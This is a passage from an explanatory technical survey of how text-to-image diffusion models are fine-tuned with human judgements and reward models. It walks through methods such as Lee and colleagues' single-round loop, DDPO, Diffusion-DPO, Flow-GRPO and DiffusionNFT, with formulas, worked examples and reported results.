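Here error is the squared error when the network predicts the clean image from a noisy one, drift is the squared distance between its prediction and the original network's, and γ sets the strength. KL-D adds γ to every reward. If two images have rewards of 0.2 and 1.8, the second counts nine times as much as the first. With γ = 2, the weights become 2.2 and 3.8, and the second counts less than twice as much. Training then comes closer to copying all of the original model's images equally, which would leave the model roughly unchanged. KL-O preserved image quality better, so the researchers used it in the main comparison.

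Both methods raised the ImageReward score on the training prompts, but reinforcement learning raised it more. The supervised models often produced oversaturated colours, and their aesthetic scores sometimes fell below the original model's. Eight people compared sets of four images from the two methods, drawn from 160 images per model, and on average preferred those from reinforcement learning for both faithfulness and quality. In tests on the rabbit prompt with and without the penalties, adding KL-O to supervised training improved its aesthetic score but generally lowered its ImageReward score, whereas reinforcement learning with its penalty scored well on both.

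This is good evidence that fresh images matter when images are selected by reward, but weak evidence against supervised fine-tuning as Meta practised it. The comparison covered only four prompts, and Fan and colleagues reported only reinforcement learning results for their larger sets of 104 and 183 prompts. More importantly, their supervised models learned from Stable Diffusion's own flawed output, while Emu learned from some of the best photographs that Meta's annotators could find. A developer who already has excellent photographs of what users want has less need to search for good images by generating new ones.

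### The order of stages in current systems

In reports from 2025 and 2026, developers describe following the standard order, with supervised fine-tuning before preference training. For the latter, most use one or both of two algorithms. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the generator on pairs of better and worse images without a separate reward model. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) generates a group of images for each prompt, scores them, and makes the above-average ones more likely. The *Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes the full sequence, and other developers add or leave out a step.

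| Report | Stages after pretraining | What supervised fine-tuning is for |
|---|---|---|
| *Seedream 3.0 Technical Report* | Continued training, supervised fine-tuning, training on human feedback, prompt rewriting | Better response to terms for style, layout and aesthetics |
| *Qwen-Image Technical Report* | Supervised fine-tuning, DPO, GRPO | Realism and fine detail |
| *NextStep-1* | Supervised fine-tuning, DPO | Complex prompts, reasoning and editing |
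| *Ovis-Image Technical Report* | Supervised fine-tuning, DPO, GRPO | Faithfulness to prompts and aesthetic quality |
| *Z-Image* | Supervised fine-tuning, compression into fewer drawing steps, DPO, GRPO, with a prompt rewriter in front | A narrower range of consistent, high-quality images |
| *HiDream-O1-Image* | Supervised fine-tuning, GRPO | Aesthetics, photorealism and reasoning about the prompt |

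The division of labour between supervised fine-tuning and preference training resembles Emu's. *Exploring the Performance Frontier of Compact Unified Image Generation Models* advises developers to use supervised fine-tuning to select the good part of what a model can already produce, not to reteach it general knowledge. Preference training then addresses the problems that the examples didn't fix. Z-Image's developers used DPO for tasks with a right answer, such as spelling and counting, with pairs assembled by a vision-language model and checked by people. The developers reserved GRPO for photorealism, beauty and the finer points of following instructions. *Visual Generation in the New Era* justifies this second stage on the grounds that imitation has a limit, presumably because a model that copies its examples perfectly is only as good as they are.

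Each stage's contribution is harder to establish. The Seedream and Z-Image reports illustrate the stages with sample pictures, which show what the developers mean but could come from favourable prompts. Ovis-Image's developers say that supervised fine-tuning substantially improved faithfulness and beauty in practice.

The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* gives the model's GenEval score as 0.87 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.91 after reinforcement learning. The position score rose from 0.76 to 0.87, and the counting score from 0.89 to 0.93. GenEval's detector makes enough mistakes that the overall gain of four points deserves some caution, but the gain in position is larger. Because the comparison starts from the supervised model, it measures what reinforcement learning added, not how much of the 0.87 the model had already reached in pretraining.

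Prompt rewriting is the easiest stage to isolate, since a developer can switch it off. *Qwen-Image-PE* (2026) tests requests with and without rewriting on a fixed generator, Qwen-Image-2.1. The generator's overall score on Qwen-Image-Bench rose from 54.36 with users' original requests to 61.52 with a rewriter that had gone through supervised fine-tuning. Creative generation gained the most, from 54.47 to 70.12, and image quality the least, from 55.09 to 57.10.

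Developers could isolate the effect of supervised fine-tuning almost as easily, because they have the pretrained weights and could run the same prompts through the generator before and after fine-tuning. Meta's researchers did this in 2023, and their comparison is still more informative about this stage than the newer reports are.

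## The case for training on a model of human judgements

Prompting requires someone to describe the desired picture in words, and supervised fine-tuning requires someone to find examples of it. People often can't do either but know the right picture when they see it. Someone who wants a poster that feels calm may not know which colours or layout would make it so, yet can pick the calmest of four drafts. Reward fine-tuning only requires people to judge finished images, because the reward model learns from those judgements.

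The judgements also concern the generator's own output, so training can address the mistakes it makes. A developer who collects photographs has to guess which ones will help. *DPOK* reports that Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced pictures related to whiskey for the prompt "Four roses", because a whiskey brand has that name. Hardly anyone assembling a training set would anticipate this mistake, but it is easy to notice in the output. Training on that prompt with the reward model ImageReward led the model to generate flowers and raised the average score from −0.52 to 1.12.

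Once the training is done, a user gets the better picture from the same plain prompt and doesn't have to learn anything.

### Knowing a good picture on sight

A prompt works only through words whose effect the generator learned from captions. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with file size. Captions rarely mention file size, so no prompt reliably produces a small file, but a program can measure the size and use it as a reward. Similarly, people who caption photographs don't write that the hands have five fingers, but viewers notice when a generated hand has six.

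*HERO* (Hiranaka, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared the rival methods on this problem, using Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the prompt "1 hand". The original model drew a normal hand 11.9% of the time. Prompts enhanced by GPT-4 lowered this to 7.5%. DreamBooth, trained on the four images that evaluators picked as best, reached 28%. Training on 1,152 human judgements reached 34.2%. Most hands were still wrong, but an earlier method had needed about 5,000 judgements to do as well.

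In each round of HERO, one person marks the good images in a new batch and picks the best. A small network learns to place the good images near the best one and the bad images further away. An image's reward is its closeness to the best one. The generator trains on this reward, and the next round starts from seeds close to those that gave good images.

The researchers also tried four other prompts, with 512 judgements for each. At five seconds an image, that takes about 43 minutes per prompt. The table shows the share of images that the evaluators counted as successes.

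| Method | One blue rose in a vase | Black cat inside a cardboard box | Narcissus and its reflection | Mountains from a train window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 35.4% | 42.2% | 40.6% | 41.2% |
| Prompt enhanced by GPT-4 | 47.9% | 36.5% | 27.6% | 93.8% |
| DreamBooth on four chosen images | 47.9% | 45.3% | 85.4% | 92.2% |
| Human judgements (HERO) | 80.7% | 75.0% | 91.2% | 99.5% |

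Rewording the prompt was nearly enough for the mountains, so a user who tried it would have had no reason to train a model. For the cat and the narcissus, it made the results worse. Training on human judgements gave the best results on all four prompts, though the comparison somewhat favours this method. Each evaluator scored the model they had trained, the researchers trained a separate model for every prompt, and part of the gain came from the favoured seeds rather than the new weights. GPT-4 also could not look at the pictures and try again, as a person would.

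Of the four prompts, the mountain prompt is the closest to an example of an unstated preference. One evaluator liked green scenery and another liked snow, and each one's model learned that preference although neither word was in the prompt.

That works because each model learned from one person. A commercial generator has to learn from many people, and people are not very good at recognising what someone else wants. *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) collected 25,205 choices that 2,659 people had made while using an image generator on the chat service Discord. A user typed a prompt, usually got four images back, and returned a favourite to the program for refinement, so the judgements were a by-product of ordinary use. Picking an image at random matched the user's choice 26.1% of the time. Other people matched it 42.0% of the time,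 and a reward model trained on such choices matched it 43.5% of the time. A reward model can predict a stranger's favourite about as well as a person can, though both are wrong more than half the time.

### An early version of the whole loop

Researchers had already used human judgements to train language models. In February 2023, Lee, Liu and colleagues at Google Research and the University of California, Berkeley, set out the full procedure for images in *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, again using Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the generator. Better methods have since replaced theirs, but the design is simple enough to follow from start to finish.

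The researchers built 2,774 prompts by combining 25 objects with six numbers, nine colours and eight backgrounds. Some prompts had one requirement, such as "A dog on the moon", and others had several, such as "Two blue dogs in the forest". The generator drew 6 or 60 images for each prompt, depending on the prompt's type, or 27,528 in all. Two people labelled the images. They saw three images from the same prompt at a time and marked each one good or bad according to whether it matched the prompt, skipping any that were hard to decide.

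The labellers marked 46.5% of the images good and 48.5% bad. The share marked good was 70.4% for colours and 66.9% for backgrounds, but only 34.4% for counts. These are not exact success rates, because the researchers had balanced the set between good and bad images. The figures do fit the researchers' remark that Stable Diffusion handled colours and backgrounds reliably and struggled with counts.

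These prompts are all easy to word. The model failed on "Two blue dogs in the forest" even though the request is clear. The experiment therefore tests whether human judgements can correct a model's mistakes, not whether they can convey a wish that the user can't express. Lee and colleagues chose a plain good-or-bad label because the prompts were clear, and they expected artistic or open-ended requests to need richer feedback, such as rankings.

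### Teaching a network to judge

The reward model takes CLIP's vectors for an image and a prompt and passes them through a small network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units each. Its output, r(image, prompt), lies between 0 and 1. CLIP itself stays fixed, so the small network only has to learn to score how well the image matches the prompt, using vectors that already contain a lot of information about both.

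The first part of its training loss compares the output with the human label y, which is 1 for good and 0 for bad:

loss₁ = average of (y − r(image, prompt))²

If the labeller marked an image good and the network gives it 0.7, the squared error is 0.09.

On its own, this loss leaves the network some room to be lazy. If most pictures of dogs in the training set are good, it can score well by liking dogs and paying little attention to the colour. Lee and colleagues dealt with this by adding a second task that needs no extra labels. They took an image that the labellers had approved for the prompt "Red dog" and had a program write altered prompts, such as "Blue dog" and "Green dog". The network then has to pick out the true prompt. The probability that it gives to prompt number i is

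P(i) = exp(r(image, promptᵢ) / T) / Σⱼ exp(r(image, promptⱼ) / T)

where the sum runs over the true prompt and all the altered ones. T is a constant that controls how strongly differences in score affect the probabilities, and the researchers set it to 2. The second loss and the total are

loss₂ = average of −log P(true prompt)

total = loss₁ + 0.5 · loss₂

Suppose the network scores the picture of the red dog 0.9 for "Red dog", 0.7 for "Blue dog" and 0.2 for "Green dog". The probability of the true prompt is then 0.38. If training lowers the score for "Blue dog" to 0.1, the probability rises to 0.42 and the loss falls. This change would not have lowered the first loss, because no labeller had judged the picture against "Blue dog".

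The researchers tested the reward model by checking how often it gave the higher score to the image people preferred from a pair. It was more accurate than CLIP's similarity score, and the second task improved its accuracy even for objects that were absent from the labelled images, where it reached about 80%. Halving the number of images per prompt made it less accurate. Lee and colleagues took the 80% as a sign that they needed more varied labels, which seems right, since a reward model that misranks one pair in five will often reward the generator for the worse image.

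### Changing the generator

The loss for the generator has two parts:

loss = average over generated images of [−r(image, prompt) · log p(image | prompt)]
 + β · average over pretraining images of [−log p(image | caption)]

Here p is the probability the generator gives an image, and β weights the second part. A diffusion model can't compute p exactly, so the program instead uses the usual squared denoising error, multiplied by the reward.

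The generated images included the ones that people had labelled and 16,000 unlabelled ones. The reward model could score these too, which is the practical reason for training one. With labels from a few people, it can score as many images as the developer wants to generate. The pretraining images were 625,000 pictures from the web collection LAION that an aesthetic predictor had rated highly. Each of the 10,000 training steps used 256 images of each kind, so the model was trained on every generated image roughly 60 times. Without the second part of the loss, which used the pretraining images, it would have been trained only on generated images.

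The reward is never negative, which weakens the claim that the generator learns from its mistakes. If the prompt asks for two dogs and the generator draws three, the image gets a reward near 0 and adds almost nothing to the training objective, so the generator isn't pushed away from it. The label "bad" helps train the reward model, but the generator mostly learns to copy its own good images, much as in supervised fine-tuning.

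In their study of Discord users' choices, Wu and colleagues found a simple use for bad images. They added "Weird image." to the prompts of images that their reward model scored low, then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on these and the high-scoring images together. To generate a picture, the program put "Weird image." in place of the empty prompt in the guidance formula, so that each step moved away from what the model had learned to associate with those words.

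### What the raters preferred

Lee and colleagues tested the fine-tuned model on 120 prompts, half of them about objects absent from the labelled data. For each prompt, nine people compared four images from the fine-tuned model with four from the original, without knowing which was which. On 50% of the prompts, at least seven of the nine judged that the fine-tuned model's images matched the text better. In their introduction, they claim an improvement of up to 47%, which is presumably this 50% minus 3% for the original model.

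The original model did slightly better on image quality, though, winning by the same margin on 15% of prompts, compared with 10% for the fine-tuned model. Lee and colleagues suspect this is partly because they had asked the labellers to focus mainly on how well the images matched the prompt.

Fine-tuning helped most with counting. On prompts about objects in the labelled data, raters said the fine-tuned model's images matched the text better 69.4% of the time for counts, 58.9% for colours and 53.3% for backgrounds. They preferred the original model's images between 10% and 15% of the time in each case, and the rest were ties. Rewording the prompt had helped least with counting, so this result is a point in favour of changing the weights, although the fine-tuned model still miscounted at times.

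The votes were also more consistent on some questions than on others. The share of wins had a standard deviation, probably between raters, of 6.8 points for matching the prompt on counts and 39.4 points for image quality on colour prompts. People can agree on whether an image shows four dogs, but they may well disagree about which image looks better. A reward model trained on judgements of beauty has to average over this disagreement.

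The average reward on the 120 prompts rose from 0.43 to 0.79. This is weaker evidence than the votes, because the same reward model also supplied the training signal.

### What the extra data did

Lee and colleagues also measured how far the model's images had drifted from real photographs. They used a measure called FID, which is calculated by passing many generated and real images through a network trained to recognise objects, then comparing the average and spread of the resulting vectors in the two groups. A lower FID means that the groups are more alike. They used about 40,000 captions from the photograph collection COCO, most of them unrelated to prompts like "a green dog", to check whether the training had made the model worse at ordinary prompts.

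| Training data | FID (lower is better) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 13.97 | 0.43 |
| Labelled images only | 26.59 | 0.69 |
| Labelled and unlabelled images | 21.02 | 0.79 |
| Labelled, unlabelled and pretraining images | 16.76 | 0.79 |

Fine-tuning on the labelled images alone raised the reward but nearly doubled FID, because the model overfitted to a small, repetitive set of its own pictures. Adding the 16,000 unlabelled images improved both measures, since the model had more varied examples to learn from and the reward model could identify the good ones.

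Adding the pretraining images left the reward at 0.79 and lowered FID further, because the model had to keep reproducing ordinary pictures while it learned about counts and colours. Together the two additions undid more than three quarters of the rise in FID, but the model's images were still somewhat further from real photographs than before fine-tuning.

FID is reasonably good at detecting this sort of damage but is a poor guide to what people like. Wu and colleagues computed it separately for images that Discord users had chosen and images they had passed over, and found no significant difference.

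### One round, not several

Lee and colleagues describe their method as repeating three steps: generate images and collect judgements, train the reward model, and fine-tune the generator. But in their experiments they ran the steps only once. The labelled and unlabelled images all came from the original Stable Diffusion, and nobody labelled images from the fine-tuned model to train it again. Black and colleagues call it a single-round version.

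The labellers could therefore correct only the mistakes of the original model. If fine-tuning introduced new ones, such as garish colours, the raters in the final evaluation might notice them, but their votes came too late to affect the training.

### The faults and the proposed cures

Fine-tuning introduced new mistakes. For some prompts, the images had oversaturated colours and no longer looked like photographs. The model sometimes duplicated objects, and it could produce less varied images for the same prompt. Lee and colleagues trace the oversaturation to the training set, where similar images had probably received high scores. A labeller asked only whether an image shows a red dog has no reason to give it a lower score for oversaturated colours.

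They proposed three changes, and researchers soon tried all of them:

- ask the labellers about more kinds of fault, such as bad colours, impossible anatomy and violations of physics
- collect more judgements, on more varied prompts, and in richer forms such as rankings
- use reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

*Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2023) took up the first idea. Three annotators examined each of about 18,000 images, marked the places that looked wrong, clicked on the words of the prompt that the image had missed, and gave separate scores for plausibility, match with the prompt, beauty and overall quality. A network then learned to predict all of these annotations. Its plausibility score had a correlation of 0.69 with the annotators' scores, compared with about 0.01 for PickScore, which learned from overall preferences. PickScore's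 developers built it to compare images for the same prompt, so a test across many prompts puts it at a disadvantage, but the gap suggests that a model trained on overall preferences can miss flaws such as broken hands and floating lamps.

Liang and colleagues then generated eight images for each of 12,564 prompts with a different generator, Google's Muse, and fine-tuned it on the best ones whose predicted plausibility passed a threshold. Six people compared images from before and after fine-tuning on 100 new prompts, and found the fine-tuned model's image more plausible 51.8% of the time and less plausible 16.8% of the time. This is decent evidence that asking about a fault helps reduce it, though the training used only one of the four scores and none of the marked places. The researchers used the marked places to find and redraw the bad parts of finished images.

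The second change came mostly from people's ordinary use of image generators. Besides the Discord choices, researchers collected more than 500,000 examples through Pick-a-Pic, a website where visitors chose between two images. For ImageReward, people ranked several images at once. These collections cover far more than dogs and donuts, but they seldom record why a person preferred an image.

Several of the same researchers tried reinforcement learning three months later in *DPOK*, which attributes the oversaturated colours to training on a fixed set of the original model's images. Fresh images gave better results in their comparison, but without the KL penalty, the model trained by reinforcement learning could still produce oversaturated colours and unnatural shapes. With the penalty, training on 104 everyday captions raised the average ImageReward score from 0.22 to 0.55, while a separate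 aesthetic score barely changed, from 5.39 to 5.43.

The loss of variety has proved harder to fix. Lee and colleagues expected larger collections of judgements and better optimisation to help with this too, but reinforcement learning didn't prevent it in Zhang and Liu's experiments three years later. Replacing their object detector with human judges wouldn't be enough, because people who judge one image at a time can't reward variety across the whole set.

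## How a reward changes the generator, and what repeating the loop adds

Lee and colleagues trained their generator mainly to reproduce images from the original model, giving more weight to those that scored well. Many later methods can also push the generator away from low-scoring images, and most generate new images during training.

### Every denoising step as a decision

A diffusion model can't compute the probability of a finished image, so DDPO, a method from Black and colleagues, uses the probability of each step instead. Most samplers add a little random noise at each step, so the next image is a draw from a bell curve whose centre the network predicts. The program can compute the probability of that draw exactly.

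In the terms of reinforcement learning, the state is the prompt, the time and the current noisy image. The action is the next, slightly cleaner image, and the reward arrives only after the last step. The program generates a batch of images, scores them, and changes the weights in the direction

g = average over images of [r(image, prompt) · Σₜ ∇ log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, prompt)]

Here ∇ log p is the change in the weights that would make a step more likely, so the steps that led to high-scoring images gain the most probability. This method is called a policy gradient. DPOK, from the same month, also uses one and adds a KL penalty.

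The formula is valid only for images drawn with the current weights, so the program would have to discard each batch after one update. To get several updates from a batch, Black and colleagues multiplied each step's term by the ratio of the step's probability under the new weights to its probability under the old ones. They also limited how far the ratio could move. This version did slightly better than the original formula.

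A policy gradient needs only a number from the scorer. When Black and colleagues rewarded small JPEG files, the model learned to drop backgrounds and smooth what remained. On that task and two others, their policy gradient method, DDPO, reached higher rewards than reward-weighted training for the same number of scored images, even though the reward-weighted version also trained on newly generated images over several rounds.

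The weakness of this method is that it needs many images. A single score for a chain of dozens of steps gives very little information about which step mattered, so the program has to average over many images to find out. DPOK mostly trained a separate model for each prompt. Black and colleagues trained on up to 398 prompts at once, but these were all names of animals.

### Following the gradient through the scorer

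If the scorer is a neural network, the program can calculate both the score and how it would change with each number in the image and then, working backwards, with each weight in the generator. The objective is the average reward, but a single image is enough to calculate which way to change the weights, whereas a policy gradient method needs many images to estimate this.

*ImageReward* (2023) introduced a method of this kind, ReFL, together with a reward model trained on 137,000 comparisons by experts. ReFL denoises an image up to a randomly chosen step, then estimates the finished image in a single jump. The reward model scores the estimate, and the program follows the gradient back through that jump. DRaFT, by Clark and colleagues, follows the gradient back through the whole sampling chain or only its last few steps. AlignProp, which Prabhudesai and colleagues released at almost the same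 time, works similarly to DRaFT.

These methods are fast, but they can't use every reward. For example, an object detector's count of chairs changes only in whole numbers, so a reward based on it has no useful gradient. Long chains are also a problem, because the program must store every step and the gradients can grow out of control. *DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) concludes that this family can tune only the late, low-noise steps.

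Early steps settle the layout and late steps refine the details, so backpropagation through the late steps probably improves colour and texture more than spatial relations such as "left of". Layout may still improve more than this division suggests, because all the steps use the same weights and training on the late ones can change what happens in the early ones.

### Learning from choices and likes without a reward model

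A developer who already has people's choices between images can skip the reward model. Diffusion-DPO, by Wallace and colleagues, takes a prompt with a preferred image W and a rejected image L. Let gain(image) be the amount by which the squared denoising error on that image has fallen since the start of training. Apart from factors for the noise level, the loss is

loss = average over pairs of −log σ(β · [gain(W) − gain(L)])

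where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how closely the model stays to the original. Training therefore makes the model better at reproducing W relative to L.

The loss depends only on the difference between the gains for W and L. Gains of 0.02 for W and −0.01 for L give the same loss as gains of −0.01 and −0.04, although in the second case the model has become worse at reproducing both images. The method also requires pairs of images from the same prompt, and in its usual form it doesn't use images the model generates during training.

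Diffusion-DPO's results depend on what the people who chose the preferred images cared about. *IterComp* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compared Diffusion-DPO with its starting model, SDXL. The average score on T2I-CompBench did not improve, going from 0.4441 to 0.4417, while an aesthetic score rose slightly, from 5.531 to 5.572.

Diffusion-KTO, the method Li and colleagues used to learn from liked and disliked images, doesn't need pairs. It maximises

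average over images of U(s · [β · log(p_new / p_original) − q])

where s is +1 for a liked image and −1 for any other, and q is a reference level that stands for how far the model has moved in general. U is an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends, so an image the model has already learned to favour or avoid adds little more. The K and T stand for Kahneman and Tversky, psychologists who argued that people judge gains and losses from a reference point.

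Likes are easy to collect, because a product only needs a thumbs-up button. But a thumbs-down on a single image may mean that the image is poor or that the prompt was hard, and a choice between two images for the same prompt avoids that ambiguity. Diffusion-KTO also usually learns from a fixed set of ratings, so if training introduces a new fault, the set won't include any dislikes of it.

### Flow-GRPO: adding noise to a deterministic model

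Policy gradients were awkward to use on flow models, which now dominate image generation. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) showed how to do it, and much of the recent research builds on its method.

In a flow model, once the seed is fixed, each step is fully determined by the previous one. Training therefore has no step probabilities to raise or lower, and sampling again from the same seed never produces a slightly different path.

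Liu and colleagues therefore add noise at every step. They let t run from 1 for pure noise to 0 for the finished image, the reverse of Z-Image's convention, so the velocity v points towards the noise and the sampler subtracts it. For a step of size h, the ordinary rule and the noisy one are

ordinary: x_next = x − h · v

noisy: x_next = x − h · [v + (σ² / 2t) · n] + σ · √h · ε

with n = x + (1 − t) · v. Here ε is fresh random noise and σ is its strength. Since x is a mixture of image and noise, n works out to be the network's own estimate of the noise in x. The noisy sampler thus removes more of the old noise than usual and puts new noise in its place. For small steps, the two samplers produce the same range of images at every t, and with 40 steps their pictures looked indistinguishable.

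Training depends on the amount of noise, σ = a · √(t / (1 − t)), where a was set to 0.7. With a = 0.1, the model explored too little and learned slowly. Far too much noise made the images so bad that they all scored zero, and training failed.

### One group worked by hand

For each prompt, Flow-GRPO draws a group of 24 images and compares every image with the rest of its group. The comparison gives each image an advantage:

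A = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

Suppose the prompt asks for five chairs and the group has only four images, which contain one, two, eight and five chairs. Flow-GRPO's reward for counting is 1 minus the ratio of the error to the number requested.

| Chairs drawn | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | −1.00 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.33 |
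| 8 | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.33 |
| 5 | 1.0 | +0.5 | +1.67 |

The mean is 0.5. The squared differences are 0.09, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.09, so the standard deviation is 0.3. Training makes the steps that led to five chairs more likely and the steps that led to the other three images less likely. Lee and colleagues' method would have trained the generator to copy all four images, with different weights.

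Dividing by the standard deviation can exaggerate small differences in reward. If the rewards were 0.49, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51, the highest- and lowest-scoring images would still get advantages of +1.41 and −1.41, although the difference between them might be noise in the scorer. If all the rewards were equal, the model would learn nothing from the group.

### Clipping and the KL penalty

The program then updates the weights to increase

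average over images and steps of min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A) − β · KL

where ρ is the ratio that DDPO also uses, a step's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. In this formula ε is a small constant and not the random noise. The clip function replaces any ρ outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of that range.

If ε = 0.2, for example, raising ρ from 1 to 1.2 for the picture with five chairs lifts the first term from 1.67 to 2.0, and raising it further adds nothing. For the picture with one chair, lowering ρ to 0.8 lifts the term from −1 to −0.8, and lowering it further adds nothing. One lucky group therefore has only a limited effect on the model. If an update instead makes the one-chair picture more likely, the minimum keeps the whole penalty. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) points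 out that ρ is always 1 when every update uses new images from the current weights, so clipping has no effect.

Each noisy step is a draw from a bell curve, so the KL penalty is proportional to the squared difference between the new and original velocities. Liu and colleagues set the penalty's weight, β, to 0.04 for GenEval and text rendering, and to 0.01 for PickScore.

The model reached 0.95 on GenEval with or without the penalty, but without it a separate image-quality score fell from 4.07 to 2.77. With the penalty, that score was 4.01, though training took longer. *GARDO* (2025) argues that the penalty can also hinder learning, because the original model is a poor model to stay close to.

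### What Flow-GRPO achieved, and at what cost

On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, training raised the overall GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.95, including increases from 0.50 to 0.95 in counting and from 0.24 to 0.99 in position. In a separate run, text accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.92. GenEval's checker supplied both the reward and the final score, so the GenEval gains show that the algorithm optimises its reward extremely well, but not that people would find the images 50% better.

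Liu and colleagues trained a LoRA on 24 A800 graphics processors. They generated the training images in 10 steps instead of 40, which made training more than four times faster. The 10-step images had blurred details and shifted colours, but training depends only on which images in a group are better, and bad images can still be ranked. Reducing the steps to five brought no consistent further gain.

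Generating images still takes the largest share of the computation. According to *SPROUT* (2026), which tries to predict which prompts are worth training on, generating and scoring images take more than half the time of each update, and doubling the number of prompts doubles the computation.

### DiffusionNFT: back to the ordinary training loss

Zheng and colleagues object that Flow-GRPO ties training to one slow kind of sampler, has to store every intermediate image, and complicates guidance. Their alternative, DiffusionNFT, keeps only the finished images. It mixes each one with noise and computes a velocity error, as in pretraining.

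The program first turns each image's score into a number r between 0 and 1:

r = 0.5 + 0.5 · clip((score − group mean) / Z, −1, 1)

An average image gets 0.5, and Z is a scale factor. The loss then uses r to combine two errors:

loss = r · ‖v⁺ − target‖² + (1 − r) · ‖v⁻ − target‖²

v⁺ = (1 − β) · v_old + β · v_new

v⁻ = (1 + β) · v_old − β · v_new

With β = 1, v⁺ is the new network's velocity, and v⁻ is that velocity reflected across the old network's velocity. Suppose one number in the old network's output is 1.0, and the target computed from an image is 1.2. If the image is as good as possible, r is 1 and the loss is lowest when the new network outputs 1.2. If the image is as bad as possible, r is 0 and the loss is lowest when the reflected value is 1.2, which means the new network outputs 0.8. For an average image, the best output is midway between these two, at the old value of 1.0.

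In this way an ordinary supervised loss can push the model away from bad images. When Zheng and colleagues removed the part of the loss that handles bad images, the rewards collapsed almost at once. Lee and colleagues also ignored bad images, but their training didn't collapse, perhaps because they never trained the generator on its own latest output.

DiffusionNFT raised the GenEval score from 0.24 to 0.98 in about 1,000 steps, while Flow-GRPO took more than 5,000 steps to reach 0.95. The gain looks larger than it is because Zheng and colleagues switched guidance off, which lowered the starting score. With guidance, the same model scores 0.63 before this training. The time saved is a more meaningful result. On four different rewards, DiffusionNFT was between 3 and 25 times faster in wall-clock time.

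A model trained on five rewards for 1,700 steps scored 0.94 on GenEval, 0.91 on text rendering and 23.80 on PickScore. A Flow-GRPO model trained on PickScore alone reached 23.50 on that measure, but its GenEval score dropped from 0.63 to 0.54. The five-reward model also improved on three scores it wasn't trained on, including ImageReward, which rose from 0.85 to 1.49. That is encouraging but not independent evidence, because ImageReward and PickScore were both trained on people's preferences between generated images.

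### The successors of 2026

Flow-GRPO gives every step in a chain the same credit for the final image, and many later methods are designed to improve on this. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) counts more than 200 papers since mid-2025. The table below covers four of the methods it describes. Two of them are compared with DanceGRPO or standard GRPO training, which closely resemble Flow-GRPO.

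| Method | What it changes | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| DenseGRPO | Estimates the finished image at every step, scores it, and credits the step with the change | PickScore 23.1, against 22.5 for Flow-GRPO; GenEval 0.74, against 0.71 |
| SuperFlow | Draws more images for prompts whose scores vary most | 1.7% to 16.0% better than Flow-GRPO, with 5.4% to 56.3% of the training steps |
| TreeGRPO | Finishes the same half-made image in several ways and compares the results | 2.4 times faster at similar quality |
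| BranchGRPO | Also branches, but chooses where according to how much the scores vary | 16% better than DanceGRPO in 55% less training time; a variant is 4.7 times faster |

The scores in this table are not a sound basis for ranking the methods. The table gives Flow-GRPO a GenEval score of 0.71, but the Flow-GRPO paper reports 0.95, so the two scores must have come from different set-ups. The savings in training time are probably more reliable than the scores, because each team measured both sides of its comparison.

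Other papers try to reduce the computation needed to generate new images for training. *OP-GRPO* (2026) reuses earlier samples and corrects for their having come from an older version of the model. *V-GRPO* (2026) also claims a large speed-up. *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) adapts DiffusionNFT to generators that predict an average velocity over a long stretch of the generation process, so they can produce an image in very few steps. The basic loop has changed little. The recipe in *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is still to generate a group of images, score them, compute the advantages and make a clipped update.

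### Fresh images or fresh judgements

Researchers use "iterative" for two different procedures. In DDPO, Flow-GRPO and DiffusionNFT, the program keeps sampling images from the generator as it changes, but the reward stays the same throughout. Lee and colleagues ran their loop only once, but they described a version in which people would also judge the new images and the developer would retrain the reward model on those judgements before continuing.

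There is good evidence that it helps to train on fresh images, meaning ones generated by a recent version of the model being trained. Liu and colleagues compared Flow-GRPO with supervised fine-tuning on the best image in each group, reward-weighted training, and a form of DPO that paired the best image with the worst. They ran each of the other three methods twice, once with all images from the original model and once switching to the latest model every 40 steps. On PickScore, DPO with fresh images scored higher than DPO with the original model's images and came second overall, behind Flow-GRPO.

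However, new images don't make up for a weak update rule. Reward-weighted training didn't improve over time in that comparison, and it had also performed worse than DDPO in 2023 despite repeated rounds.

Generating every batch of images with the latest weights can also make training unstable. Zheng and colleagues found that DiffusionNFT improved fastest at first when they did this, but then collapsed. They instead generated the images with a copy of the model whose weights follow the latest ones with a delay. Training was stable but slow when the delay was too long, so they started with a short delay and lengthened it.

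The argument for fresh judgements is that a reward model may misjudge images unlike those the raters saw. If the original generator never drew a five-legged chair, the raters never rejected one, and the reward model may not have learned to give such chairs low scores. If it happens to score them highly, training will produce more of them, because training favours whatever the reward model overrates. A new round of judgements would include some of these chairs, and raters would mark them down.

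*CoRe* (2026) describes a distribution shift in which the generator's images move away from those the reward model was trained on, making the reward model's scores unreliable. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) lists this as a common problem for reward models that score finished images.

New judgements can also be more informative than old ones. Once nearly every image shows the right number of chairs, a reward model trained to spot wrong counts gives almost all of them the same score. Raters could compare the new images on something else, such as whether the chairs look comfortable.

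Judging every cycle's images would take people too long. Zheng and colleagues used 48 groups of 24 images in each cycle, or 1,152 images. At the five seconds per image that HERO assumes, one person would need 96 minutes to judge one cycle's images, and training takes hundreds of cycles or more. People therefore have to judge new images in occasional rounds, with a reward model scoring images between rounds.

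### What happened over several rounds

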